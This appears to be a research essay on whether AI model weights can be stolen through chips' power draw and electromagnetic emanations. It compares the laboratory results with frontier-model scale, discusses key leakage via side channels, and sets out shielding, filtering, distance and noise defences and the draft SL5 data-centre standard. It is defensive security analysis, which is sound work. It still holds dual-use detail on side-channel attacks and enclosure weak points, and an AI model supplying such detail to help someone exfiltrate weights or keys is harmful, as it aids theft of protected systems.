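RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) assumes that a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage. One terabyte holds 500 billion weights at 16 bits each. The most parameters anyone has reported recovering from a GPU is 9,564, from the Jetson Nano. That attack took six minutes per weight. At that speed, one machine would need about 5.7 million years to recover 500 billion weights. Faster computers would shorten this a great deal, so the figure is only a rough measure of the gap between the laboratory result and a frontier model.

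A network's depth may be a bigger obstacle to extracting its weights than its size. In the noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the number of traces needed grew steeply with the number of layers, while the total number of weights seemed to make little difference. Their deepest network had 21 layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 Transformer layers, each containing several matrix multiplications, and Google's PaLM has 118. Qaiss and colleagues think their techniques are unlikely to scale to such models, but they are extrapolating from image classifiers, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a language model.

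### Parallel arithmetic

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured how well multiplying in parallel hides a weight. They built a simple accelerator on a reconfigurable chip and varied the number of units that multiplied at the same time. Each unit handled one neuron, multiplying the current input by its own 8-bit weight and adding the product to its running sum. All the units received the same input simultaneously, because neurons in one layer often share their inputs.

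With a single unit, about 20,000 traces of the chip's total power draw were enough to recover the first two weights, but with eight units, even 100,000 traces were not enough to recover any weight reliably. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attack fails at eight units or just above eight. The limit was the same when the attacker already knew all the earlier weights in the unit under attack, and the results were similar with weights from a trained network.

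Brosch and colleagues also simulated the attack without any noise, and it still failed at about 15 units because the units share the same input. Suppose two units have the weights 3 and 6. If the input is 5, their products are 15 (1111 in binary) and 30 (11110), which both contain four ones. Doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end, so the two products contain the same number of ones whatever the input is. An attacker who sees only the number of ones can't tell the two weights apart.

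Most pairs of weights don't match this neatly, and the match loosens as the running sums build up. But the units' activity still tends to rise and fall together. With enough units, some wrong guess fits the total power draw better than the right one. Averaging over many traces reduces random noise but not this overlap, because the overlap recurs whenever the same inputs do.

An Nvidia A100 has 3,456 multiply-and-add units for 64-bit numbers alone, more than 400 times the eight at which the attack failed. It has more for the shorter numbers that AI models use. The comparison is loose because a GPU's units don't all share one input, and Brosch and colleagues warn that their limit may not apply to designs that feed different inputs to different units. Their chip also ran at 1 megahertz, less than a thousandth of an A100's clock speed.

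The study covered only the whole device's power draw. The attacks on the Jetson boards, which measured the field close to an opened chip, succeeded despite far more parallel work. The study's result is therefore good evidence that weights would be very hard to read from an accelerator's power supply, but weaker evidence about the field right beside the chip.

### Many chips and many customers

Every published attack on weights has targeted a model running on a single chip. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold its weights. A recording of one chip could at best reveal the part of the model on that chip. The neighbouring chips do similar work at the same time, so a receiver further away would pick up their signals together.

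Each chip also works on many customers' requests at once. Fetching weights from memory takes time, so the software usually groups requests into a batch and uses each weight for all of them. On the Orin Nano, a batch of 16 inputs gave little protection, less than doubling the number of traces the attack needed. But the researchers knew the inputs, and in one of the language-model tests by Horvath and colleagues, all the requests in the batch were identical. A commercial batch contains different requests from people the attacker doesn't know.

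Unknown inputs are a more basic obstacle than noise, because correlation power analysis works only if the attacker knows what the chip multiplied each weight by. Even a customer of the service knows only one of the requests in the batch.

A customer doesn't fully know the input from that request either. The model turns each word into a list of numbers, which it looks up in a table of weights. Anyone can look up those numbers for Llama because Meta publishes its weights, but the developer of a closed model keeps this table secret along with the other weights.

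### Cooling hardware and guards

The Orin Nano's chip lacks the metal lid that covers many of the more powerful processors. An H100 can draw 700 watts and needs a large heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate pressed against it. This cooling hardware keeps a sensor away from the chip, and the server may overheat if someone disturbs it. It is less clear how much the hardware weakens the chip's radio signal, since the RTX 4090 gaming GPU leaked with its ordinary cooler in place. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of a liquid-cooled AI server.

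Anyone can buy a Jetson board and take it apart at home, but the servers in a data centre are protected by guards and locked rooms. The antenna that picked up the faint signal from Llama's weights was only one metre away, and an outsider beyond the fence would be much further from the servers.

An insider or a supplier could get close enough to a server to pick up its emanations. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed. But a person who can reach the server rarely needs its emanations, because simpler attacks are possible. According to RAND, an attacker with physical access to a system can usually get access to the information on it. For example, the attacker can install a device that captures data when an authorised user next unlocks the machine.

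### Studies of data-centre chips

No published study appears to have recovered any weights from a data-centre accelerator through its power draw or emanations. Researchers have studied these chips for other purposes. Gargiulo and Kulp used the current flowing into an H200 to tell training from inference, and Kimpson used a GPU's supply current to check what kind of work it was doing.

Chaudhuri and colleagues came closer to model theft by identifying known models running on an A40 GPU from its power and temperature readings. However, they got only seven readings a second. The GPU does trillions of calculations between readings, so the effect of a single weight can't be isolated from them.

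A newer study, *PAGE404* (2026), examined chips that combine a CPU and a GPU, such as Nvidia's GH200. It showed that when cloud customers share such a chip, one customer's program could identify the architecture of another customer's language model and infer some information about the prompt. The leak came from how the hardware moves data between CPU and GPU memory. It involved no emanations, so shielding would not prevent it.

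The lack of a published attack on weights is only weak evidence that these chips are safe, because few outsiders have been able to try one. IAPS says that AI hardware is difficult for independent researchers to study because its designs are proprietary, and that it is probably poorly defended against side channels. RAND also considers accelerators more vulnerable because they are relatively new. Manufacturers can test their own chips, but they don't have to publish the results.

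### What governments may know

Governments have been far ahead of public research on emanations before, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, pointed out in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). Several countries knew about such attacks around the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper appeared only in 1985. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

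A government may therefore have better equipment and methods than any described in the open literature. But better equipment alone would probably not be enough to recover a deep network's weights. In the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, rounding and repetitive data hid some weights even from an attacker with perfect measurements. A government would also need a much better way of inferring weights from its measurements. It might have one, but no public evidence suggests that it does. The early secret successes are also a poor guide, because teletypewriters and cipher machines handled one character at a time.

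### A fine-tuned addition as a smaller target

An attacker might not want a whole model. If a company has adapted a public model with LoRA, only the added weights are secret.

LoRA saves space by storing the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables:

new weights = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, A and B contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. A company that adapted two such tables in each of 32 layers would have about 4.2 million secret weights.

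That is tiny compared with 500 billion, but still about 440 times the number reported from the Jetson Nano. Many of the other obstacles remain, including unknown inputs and parallel arithmetic. If a company adds B × A to W before it runs the model, the accelerator never handles the two small tables separately. And the argument doesn't apply to a frontier model that its developer trained from scratch, because none of its weights are public.

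### A key instead of the weights

Emanations could more plausibly help a thief by revealing an encryption key than by leaking the weights themselves. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because there are so many weights and side channels carry so little information. But if the weights are stored encrypted, a side channel that reveals the key could let a thief decrypt a stolen copy. A side channel could also reveal a password or another credential that gives access to the weights.

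Suppose a side channel leaked 1,000 bits a second without errors, a rate chosen only for illustration. A terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second.

Nevo's example of a side channel is an attack on RSA, a widely used encryption method. RSA raises a number to a secret power, which computers do efficiently by squaring and multiplying. To compute x¹³, for example, a computer can square x and multiply by x to get x³, square that to get x⁶, square again to get x¹², and multiply by x to get x¹³. The order of these operations depends on the power's binary digits, which are 1101 for 13. For each digit after the first, the computer squares the result, then also multiplies by x if the digit is 1.

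If squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of electricity, a recording of the power draw can reveal the order of operations and therefore the secret key. Nevo notes that this attack is well over a decade old, and modern software commonly avoids the pattern. But researchers keep finding new ways to extract keys. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment.

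These experiments did not target the hardware that handles keys in an AI data centre, so they show only that keys are a much easier kind of secret to steal than weights. A thief with the key would still need the encrypted weight file, and copying terabytes out of a data centre unnoticed is difficult. Stealing the key would be one step in a theft that also involved hacking or an insider. Defenders therefore need to worry about more than the accelerators, because a processor that handles keys, or an administrator's laptop, may leak something more useful to a thief.

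### Easier ways to steal a model

RAND's report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. Side channels are one of them, along with guessing passwords, exploiting software flaws, bribing employees and seizing the building by military force. RAND drew up the list from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies. It then asked experts how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, the strongest being state operations with very large resources.

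The experts disagreed about side channels more than about most other attacks. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps were necessary, so working out an administrator's password from the sound of the keyboard would count. Including side channels on the list is therefore not evidence that anyone can read weights from an accelerator's emanations.

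Thieves have simpler ways to steal weights than capturing emanations. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently by 2024. RAND cites reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak is known to have involved emanations. Many leading AI companies also use software called Ray, and RAND describes flaws in it that let attackers compromise models and access sensitive data. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

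Employees are another weak point. Nevo asks listeners to imagine a company that gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none leaks the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The 98% is an assumption, but the example shows how quickly small individual risks add up.

Jaikaran and Benson reach a similar conclusion about spying in general, writing that ordinary cyberattacks are so successful that spies don't need indirect methods "except in the most unique circumstances". They add that an intelligence service might still prefer emanations because it can listen passively, without planting malware or a nearby sensor that someone might discover. This advantage mostly disappears for model weights, because guards could find a receiver that has to be within about a metre of the server.

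Emanations are also an awkward way to steal an architecture, even though researchers have had much more success recovering architectures than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, notes that some design secrets can be conveyed in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An engineer can remember an architecture and take that knowledge to another company, which is impossible with a terabyte of weights.

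The last premise of the beacon lesson is that exploiting the emission is easier for an attacker than the alternatives. This is true of a radar crew that transmits, but at present it is usually false for both model weights and architectures. An AI company's accelerators leak a signal that is hard to receive and harder to interpret, and attackers have better opportunities through its software and staff.

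### When the other routes close

This ranking depends on how poor the other defences are. A report on data-centre security, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither existing data centres nor AI companies were secure enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing weights. As long as that is true, a company that spends heavily on shielding but leaves its networks exposed is protecting itself against the wrong attack.

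Suppose a company faces a 20% chance of losing its weights to hackers in a given year and a 0.1% chance of losing them through emanations. These numbers are invented and leave out every other kind of theft. Emanations then account for about 0.5% of the risk. If the company cuts the risk from hacking to 0.2%, emanations account for a third of the remaining risk, although the accelerators leak no more than before. The risk from emanations may also rise in absolute terms, because a government that can no longer hack its way in has more reason to invest in other methods.

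RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that would tightly restrict network routes by dividing a data centre into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The software would be fixed and physical access restricted. RAND says operators could build such centres with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they are so restrictive.

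A data diode controls what passes along a network cable, but does not stop leakage through the current an accelerator draws or the electromagnetic field around it. A dishonest employee or a compromised supplier would also remain a threat. Protection against emanations therefore makes most sense for a company that has already dealt with easier attacks and wants to withstand the best-resourced states, which is the aim of SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels.

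Such a company can't put off the decision until every other defence is in place. IAPS notes that building security features into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option. An operator planning a building now has to judge how attractive emanations will be to a thief years later, when its networks may be much harder to break into.

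## What shielding, filtering and distance protect

A radar can't work inside a closed metal box. If the box weakened signals by 100 dB, the transmission would lose 100 dB going out and the echo would lose another 100 dB coming back. An AI accelerator doesn't need to transmit, and its results can leave through optical fibre, which carries light instead of electric current, so its owner can enclose it completely without making it work less well. The enclosure adds expense, makes cooling harder and requires maintenance, mostly because of the openings that any useful enclosure must have.

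### How metal weakens a signal

A radio wave consists of an electric field and a magnetic field that vary together. In open air the two have a fixed ratio, which engineers call the wave impedance (377 ohms). In metal the ratio is a tiny fraction of that, and the mismatch makes most of the wave bounce off. The part that enters drives currents in the metal, and these turn its energy into heat. Naval Facilities Engineering Command's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a US Navy handbook, adds the two effects in decibels:

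shielding = reflection loss + absorption loss,

plus a correction that matters only when absorption is weak.

How much a metal sheet absorbs depends on its thickness relative to the skin depth, the distance over which the fields in the metal fall to about 37% of their strength. Each skin depth of metal absorbs 8.7 dB. In copper, the skin depth is about 0.065 millimetres at 1 megahertz, so a sheet half a millimetre thick absorbs about 67 dB. At 1 kilohertz, the skin depth is about 2 millimetres and the same sheet absorbs only 2 dB. Researchers have read GPUs from across a room using signals at much higher frequencies than these, which thin metal stops easily. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command says that two layers of galvanised steel, each about half a millimetre thick, are generally enough.

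Metal shields work less well against slowly changing magnetic fields. The metal absorbs these fields poorly, and it also reflects them poorly, because the wave impedance close to a source such as a loop of cable is low and therefore closer to the metal's own. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's datasheet, lists figures for an enclosure sold for high-security rooms. The enclosure weakens radio waves by 100 to 110 dB from 30 megahertz to 40 gigahertz. It weakens magnetic fields by 100 dB at 100 kilohertz, 56 dB at 14 kilohertz and only 20 dB at 1 kilohertz.

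What passes through at such low frequencies can't contain much information, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out. The most that any channel can carry is

C = B × log₂(1 + S),

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B the range of frequencies available in hertz and S the signal-to-noise ratio. With 1,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, C is 1,000 bits per second. If an enclosure then weakens the signal by 20 dB, C drops to about 14 bits per second, at which a terabyte of weights would take some 18,000 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would still take only 18 seconds. These are upper limits, which only a covert channel with a well-designed sender could approach. An accelerator that leaks by accident would reveal much less, though slow signals could still show whether it is busy.

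### A hundred decibels or a hundred kilometres

An enclosure with a loss of 100 dB lets out one ten-billionth of the power. Distance is far less effective. In free space, moving ten times farther away cuts the received power by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, so a receiver one metre from the source would have to move 100 kilometres away to lose 100 dB. A fence 100 metres from the servers provides 40 dB of loss relative to one metre. The two losses add, so the enclosure and the fence together provide 140 dB.

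An eavesdropper can make up for a weaker signal by averaging more traces, but needs ten times as many for every 10 dB lost. The language-model experiment by Horvath and colleagues used 2 million traces from one metre away and produced only a ranking of candidates for three weights. Getting the same result from 100 metres would take 20 billion traces, or more than six years at 100 traces a second. From one metre away but through a 100 dB enclosure, it would take more than six million years at the same rate.

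This arithmetic assumes that the noise comes from the receiver or its surroundings. An enclosure weakens the signal and the noise from neighbouring chips inside it equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. The enclosure protects the signal by making it far weaker than the noise that the receiver can't avoid.

Distance gives more protection at low frequencies, where metal shielding is least effective. In the near field of a small source, fields fall with the cube of the distance, so an eavesdropper ten times farther away receives a signal 60 dB weaker. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command puts the edge of the near field at the wavelength divided by 2π, which is about 48 kilometres at 1 kilohertz, so a whole data-centre site lies well inside it. However, fields fall this steeply only at distances that are large compared with the source, so they fall more slowly close to a long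 power cable.

### Doors, seams, vents and pipes

Leaks usually limit an enclosure's shielding more than its metal walls do. Suppose that 99% of the surface provides 100 dB of shielding, but leaks around a door reduce the remaining 1% to 60 dB. If the signal reaches all parts equally, that 1% lets out about 100 times as much power as the rest. The enclosure as a whole then provides only 80 dB, and thicker walls would barely improve it.

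Doors are the weakest part of a shielded room, according to a Naval Facilities Engineering Command handbook. A shielded door needs electrical contact with its frame all the way round, usually through rows of springy metal fingers that bend, get dirty and corrode. The handbook cites a 1983 US Army study in which two common types of door lost as much as 15 dB of shielding within four months of routine use, enough to let out about 32 times as much power. Doors with an inflatable seal perform best but take seven seconds or more to open. At busy entrances, designers often build a small shielded lobby with two doors that can't both be open at once.

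Shielding can also leak at its seams. Bolted panels touch only at microscopic high points, which can rust or tarnish. A gap can then act as an antenna, because currents on the inside of the wall have to flow around it and set up fields on the outside. Welded seams last longer. Bolted enclosures are usually cheaper for small rooms, but the Naval Facilities Engineering Command expects welding to pay off above about 1,000 square feet (93 square metres).

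Vents let air through by exploiting the fact that radio waves can't travel freely down a metal tube that is too narrow for their wavelength. For a round, air-filled tube, waves die away below a cutoff frequency of

f = 6,929 / D megahertz,

where D is the diameter in inches. Well below the cutoff, the loss is about

32 × L / D decibels,

where L is the tube's length. A typical vent is a metal honeycomb one inch deep with cells a quarter of an inch wide (25 by 6 millimetres). Its cutoff is about 28 gigahertz, and it blocks lower frequencies by up to 128 dB. At 10 gigahertz, which is closer to the cutoff, it still provides about 119 dB.

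Cooling pipes are tubes too, but they are usually wide, which lowers their cutoff. A metal pipe 10 centimetres across has a cutoff of about 1.8 gigahertz, and some GPU clocks run faster than that. Filling the pipe with water lowers the cutoff by a factor of about nine, because radio waves travel that much more slowly in water, although the water also absorbs part of the signal. For larger pipes, the Naval Facilities Engineering Command recommends an insert with many narrow channels, but the insert makes the coolant harder to pump. A metal pipe can also conduct signals along its wall, so secure installations include a six-inch (15-centimetre) section of plastic pipe just outside the shield.

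NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994) reflects these weaknesses. Testers measure around the whole door frame, at ducts and filters, at every joint they can reach, and at intervals across the walls, floor and ceiling. The lowest result counts as the enclosure's performance. With proper maintenance, the enclosure must keep that performance for at least five years. *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a newer US construction guide from the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications, has separate tests for whether a door can bear a load, whether it sags and whether it closes properly.

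### Why power lines need filters

A metal wire that passes through the wall can undo the shielding, because it picks up fields on the inside and radiates them on the outside. Optical fibre solves this for data, but power has to arrive on metal conductors.

A power filter lets slow changes in current through and stops fast ones. Its coils oppose a change in current more strongly the faster it is, and its capacitors give fast changes an easy path back to the metal enclosure. A coil opposes a 60-megahertz signal a million times as strongly as the 60-hertz mains current. NSA 94-106 requires power filters to weaken signals by at least 100 dB from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz while reducing the supply voltage by no more than 2%.

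Changes in power draw slower than 1 kilohertz fall outside the filter's range, and some of them can't be filtered out. A GPU uses more energy when it is busy, and that energy has to come through the power line. If a job raises the power draw for a minute, the increase will be measurable on the line outside the filter. Smoothing it out would take a battery or other energy storage. Filters should therefore hide the rapid variation that might identify weights, but they do much less to hide when a large job starts or stops.

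Filters can also perform worse in a building than in the laboratory. In early tests of installed filters, the US Navy found 20 to 30 dB less protection than the required 100 dB at frequencies from 14 kilohertz to several megahertz. The standard laboratory test puts the same fixed resistance on both sides of the filter, which doesn't match a real power line and load. Heavy currents can also saturate the magnetic cores of the filter's coils, which makes the filter less effective at the low end of its frequency range.

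An AI rack that uses 100 kilowatts from a three-phase, 415-volt supply draws about 139 amps per phase. In 1988, the Naval Facilities Engineering Command advised designers to keep each filter at or below 100 amps where possible, because most manufacturers could not test above that. Manufacturers may be able to test at higher currents now, and an operator can also connect filters in parallel, but each filter takes up space and gives off heat.

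### What gets past these measures

Shielding, filtering and distance protect against an attacker who is outside, but they do little against one who has a sensor, an accomplice or software inside.

| Threat | Metal enclosure | Power filter | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver outside | Strong protection if the openings are sound | None | 20 dB for each tenfold increase |
| Sensor on the power line outside | None | Hides fast changes but not slow ones | Little |
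| Sensor inside the enclosure | None | None | None |
| Tampered part in a server | Blocks radio messages from it | Blocks fast signals it sends along the power line | Weakens radio messages from it |
| Theft over the network | None | None | None |

An enclosure still makes a hidden sensor harder to use. The sensor can't broadcast its recordings through the wall, so someone has to come back for it or find a way to send the data over the network.

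Shielding each rack separately protects against more people than shielding the whole room. In a shielded room, a technician with a receiver in a bag is on the same side of the metal as the accelerators, but with shielded racks the technician is outside the metal until someone opens a rack. The drawback is that separate enclosures multiply the number of doors, vents and filters that can fail.

Horvath and colleagues make a similar distinction between far-field and near-field leakage. They think metal shielding would solve the far-field leakage they found, without masking or shuffling. This fits the physics, though they report no measurements of a shielded GPU. They expect shielding to be harder to rely on in the near field, where the attacker is assumed to have the device and can do anything to it. Shielding therefore suits a guarded data centre much better than a drone or camera, whose buyer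 can take the cover off.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

The most detailed public proposal for protecting AI data centres against emanations is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, published version 0.1 in March. The standard is designed to counter an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. This first draft concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and hardware.

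The draft calls for construction that meets "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Which parts apply depends on whether a company mainly fears theft of weights and keys, or also fears sabotage and theft of research ideas. All equipment connected to the protected network must be in a "Red Zone", an area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices and normally no windows.

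The short text on emanations supplements PE-19(1), the NIST control that is in none of the agency's standard baselines. The text calls for Red Zones to have shielding that keeps radio signals from getting out, and separately conditioned power to keep information from leaking through the supply line. For details it refers to TEMPEST/1-92, a 1992 US government document. Judging by its title, that document sets out laboratory tests for equipment, so it may not explain how to build a room.

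Computers that process the most sensitive models must also be in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. This requirement adds a lot, because ICD 705 alone does not guarantee strong shielding. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article from In Compliance Magazine, explains that ICD 705 rooms often take advantage of the distance to the edge of the site. A room that meets NSA 94-106 needs metal on all six sides, with shielded doors and filters, and can often provide 100 dB of shielding up to 10 gigahertz. A second article from the magazine adds that a design based on the general ICD 705 recommendations would need substantial changes to reach that performance.

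Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full NSA 94-106 performance or something less, or whether to isolate the most sensitive computers by rack, room or building. They also ask how to separate power and cooling systems that serve more than one Red Zone. The company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether that provides as much assurance as government approval. This matters particularly for shielding, because a worn door seal looks much like a good one and can only be detected by measurement.

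Other parts of the draft deal with threats that shielding can't stop. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Accelerators need protection against tampering, including around the circuits that handle decrypted data. Hardware must also limit how fast data can leave the area that contains the weights, so that copying them out would take too long even if nobody noticed.

### Other standards for AI data centres

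The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that widely used security standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations except for classified work. It recommends starting from existing standards and adding requirements for AI, as the SL5 draft does. APC Technology's *Electromagnetic security a critical requirement for modern data centres* identifies similar gaps in Europe. The international standard ISO 27001 leaves emanation controls to each company's risk assessment, and the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity doesn't specifically mention radio shielding. APC sells shielding, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion.

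NATO governments have their own rules for classified equipment. SDIP-27 limits what the equipment may emit, with stricter limits where an eavesdropper could get closer. A companion document, SDIP-29, covers installation, including cable separation, power filters, shielded rooms and ventilation, according to ETM's *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*. ETM sells racks built to these standards, so rack-scale shielding is already available commercially, but that doesn't show it can cope with the heat of an AI server.

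Besides data diodes, RAND's design for secure inference data centres uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. A proof that a program never sends out the weights doesn't cover the current the chip draws while running it.

The US government has begun work on its own standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July 2026 draft for NIST, reports that established standards specifically for AI data-centre security were lacking. The draft covers the computing systems and mentions side-channel attacks between customers who share hardware. It leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate effort, where most shielding requirements would belong.

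The same month, the programme of a two-day workshop at NIST (2026) listed a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", a proposed adaptation of ICD 705 that would cover emanation protection for frontier AI data centres. The listing shows that the idea has reached the people who write federal guidance, but it doesn't commit NIST to adopting it.

### Cost, cooling and adoption

There is little independent evidence on cost, and most of it is old. One contractor in GAO's 1986 audit saved $800,000 by dropping two planned enclosures, so they would have cost at least $400,000 each on average. An undated paper from SANS, a security training organisation, calls TEMPEST certification extremely expensive for private companies and says the expense led to a cheaper, less secure standard called ZONE. Neither source covers anything like an AI data centre.

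A panel organised by Bastille went further and called blocking radio signals with metal cages "cost-prohibitive and prone to failure over time". Bastille sells radio monitoring, which competes with shielding for the same budgets, and the panel was mainly concerned with unauthorised wireless devices. But its technical reasons are sound. Seals wear out, and pipes and cables have to pass through the walls, as the Naval Facilities Engineering Command had explained decades earlier. The Navy still kept building shielded rooms, and by 1988 many of its systems needed more than 20,000 square feet (1,858 square metres) of shielded floor, so size alone is no reason to rule out shielding a data hall.

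Heat is harder to deal with. Removing 100 kilowatts from a shielded rack with air that warms by 15°C on the way through takes about 5.5 cubic metres of air a second. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command recommends keeping the air below 1,000 feet a minute (about 5 metres a second), partly to limit noise. At that speed, the rack needs about 1.1 square metres of honeycomb for the incoming air and the same for the outgoing air, which is nearly its whole front and back. A data hall can tolerate more noise than an office, but pushing air through the honeycomb faster takes more fan power.

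Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air. If it warms by 10°C, about 2.4 litres a second will remove the same 100 kilowatts, and a pipe four centimetres wide can carry that flow at a moderate speed. The rack needs two such pipes, with inserts and plastic sections, in place of two large vents. Liquid cooling, which some AI servers already use, should therefore make shielded racks easier to build.

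Repairs are another difficulty. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures in AI data centres happen daily and sometimes hourly. If every rack has a shielded door, technicians will break the shield each time they open one, and they will eventually wear out the seals. The operator can shut down a rack before opening it, but this also takes its working accelerators out of service.

It is not publicly clear whether any AI developer has installed such shielding. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though it notes that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing its contents. It does not report that either company has built such racks or rooms. A developer that had built them might prefer to keep them secret, since a description of the shielding would help an attacker look for weak points.

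## What noise, jamming, silence and decoys protect

Shielding and distance weaken the signal that reaches an eavesdropper, while noise, jamming, silence and decoys mostly leave it at full strength but mask it, interrupt it or mix it with false ones. These methods protect an accelerator less than a radar, mainly because someone stealing weights has more time. A missile may have only seconds to find a radar before the radar stops transmitting, but an eavesdropper could record the same weights in use for months.

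### Noise and averaging

Adding noise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, but an eavesdropper can raise it again by averaging. Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), explains the arithmetic with two recordings of the same signal. Adding them together doubles the signal's voltage, which quadruples its power. The noise differs between the recordings, so it partly cancels and its power only doubles. The ratio therefore improves by a factor of two, or 3 dB. With N recordings, the gain in decibels is

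gain = 10 × log₁₀ N.

If a defender makes the noise 20 dB stronger, the eavesdropper needs 100 times as many traces to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. Kuhn's paper shows text received from a laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, after averaging 12 repeats of the picture over 160 milliseconds. With 20 dB more noise, the same result would have taken 1,200 repeats and 16 seconds. Many people leave a page on the screen for longer than that, though 1,200 repeats are harder to line up than 12.

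An eavesdropper can keep collecting traces of the same weights until the weights change. An accelerator that runs the same model 100 times a second for 90 days produces about 780 million traces. The language-model experiment by Horvath and colleagues used 2 million to rank candidates for three weights. With 20 dB more noise, the same experiment would need 200 million traces, which would take 23 days to collect at that rate. With 30 dB more, it would need 2 billion, more than the accelerator produces in 90 days. Enough noise can therefore protect the weights until they change, but a moderate amount only delays the eavesdropper.

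Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete*, give a limit on what each trace can reveal. If the noise follows a bell curve, one reading contains at most

½ × log₂(1 + S)

bits of information about a secret value, where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. At −20 dB this is about 0.007 bits, so an 8-bit weight takes at least 1,100 traces. At −40 dB it takes at least 111,000. The information per trace keeps shrinking as the noise grows, but it never reaches zero.

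These rules describe a single value and don't carry over exactly to a whole model. In the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, doubling the noise from four bit flips to eight, which quadruples its power, only doubled the number of traces needed for a working copy.

Adding noise inside a chip is expensive because something has to draw the extra current. Standaert (2016), in *High (Physical) Security & Lightweight (Symmetric) Cryptography*, estimates how much noise protects a circuit that encrypts with AES. If an attacker needs 10 traces to find a piece of the key when the circuit handles 8 bits at a time, the attacker needs 40 when it handles 32, because the other 24 bits act as noise, and 160 when it handles 128. But the 32-bit circuit also costs about four times as much as the 8-bit one, so protection grows only in proportion to cost. By the same reasoning, a company that hid each accelerator's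 power draw behind three others doing unrelated work would pay for four times the hardware, and an eavesdropper would need about four times as many traces.

Measurements on real hardware are consistent with this. In *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware*, Moradi, Mischke and Paar (2011) found that added noise, shuffling and masking increased the number of traces their attack needed.

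### Noise that an eavesdropper can predict

An eavesdropper can reduce random noise by averaging, but if they know the noise, they can subtract it directly. MIRI cites a demonstration in which ordinary radios suppressed a known noise signal by 39 dB, a factor of about 8,000. Inspectors could use this to listen through their own jamming, but so could a thief who had stolen the jammer's pattern. A noise generator therefore needs a source of randomness that nobody can guess or copy, and its pattern must be kept secret.

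Ordinary computation can be predictable too. In Standaert's example, the extra 24 bits act as noise only while the attacker ignores them. An attacker who guesses all 32 bits together can predict their combined effect. The number of traces needed then falls back towards 10, but the attacker must search about 4.3 billion guesses instead of 256. Unrelated work on an accelerator gives similar protection for as long as it is impractical to predict.

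Noise is much harder to remove if it repeats along with the signal in a pattern the eavesdropper doesn't know. In a mailing-list post about computer monitors, Kuhn (1998) pointed out that a screen redraws the same picture repeatedly, so an eavesdropper can easily suppress unrelated noise by averaging. A good jammer would therefore have to produce a signal correlated with the picture. Kuhn knew of patents for such jammers but doubted they were widely used, and preferred shielding.

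An accelerator can produce something similar by accident. Brosch and colleagues found that averaging could not remove the overlap between arithmetic units on their chip. But that protection came from the chip's design, so a defender can't assume another accelerator will have it.

### How much cover neighbours give

Other machines already provide noise. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016), a survey of hardware countermeasures, counts even another processor core doing an unrelated task as noise. If an eavesdropper targets one of 1,000 accelerators but receives them all equally strongly, the other 999 together have about 1,000 times the target's power, a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 dB.

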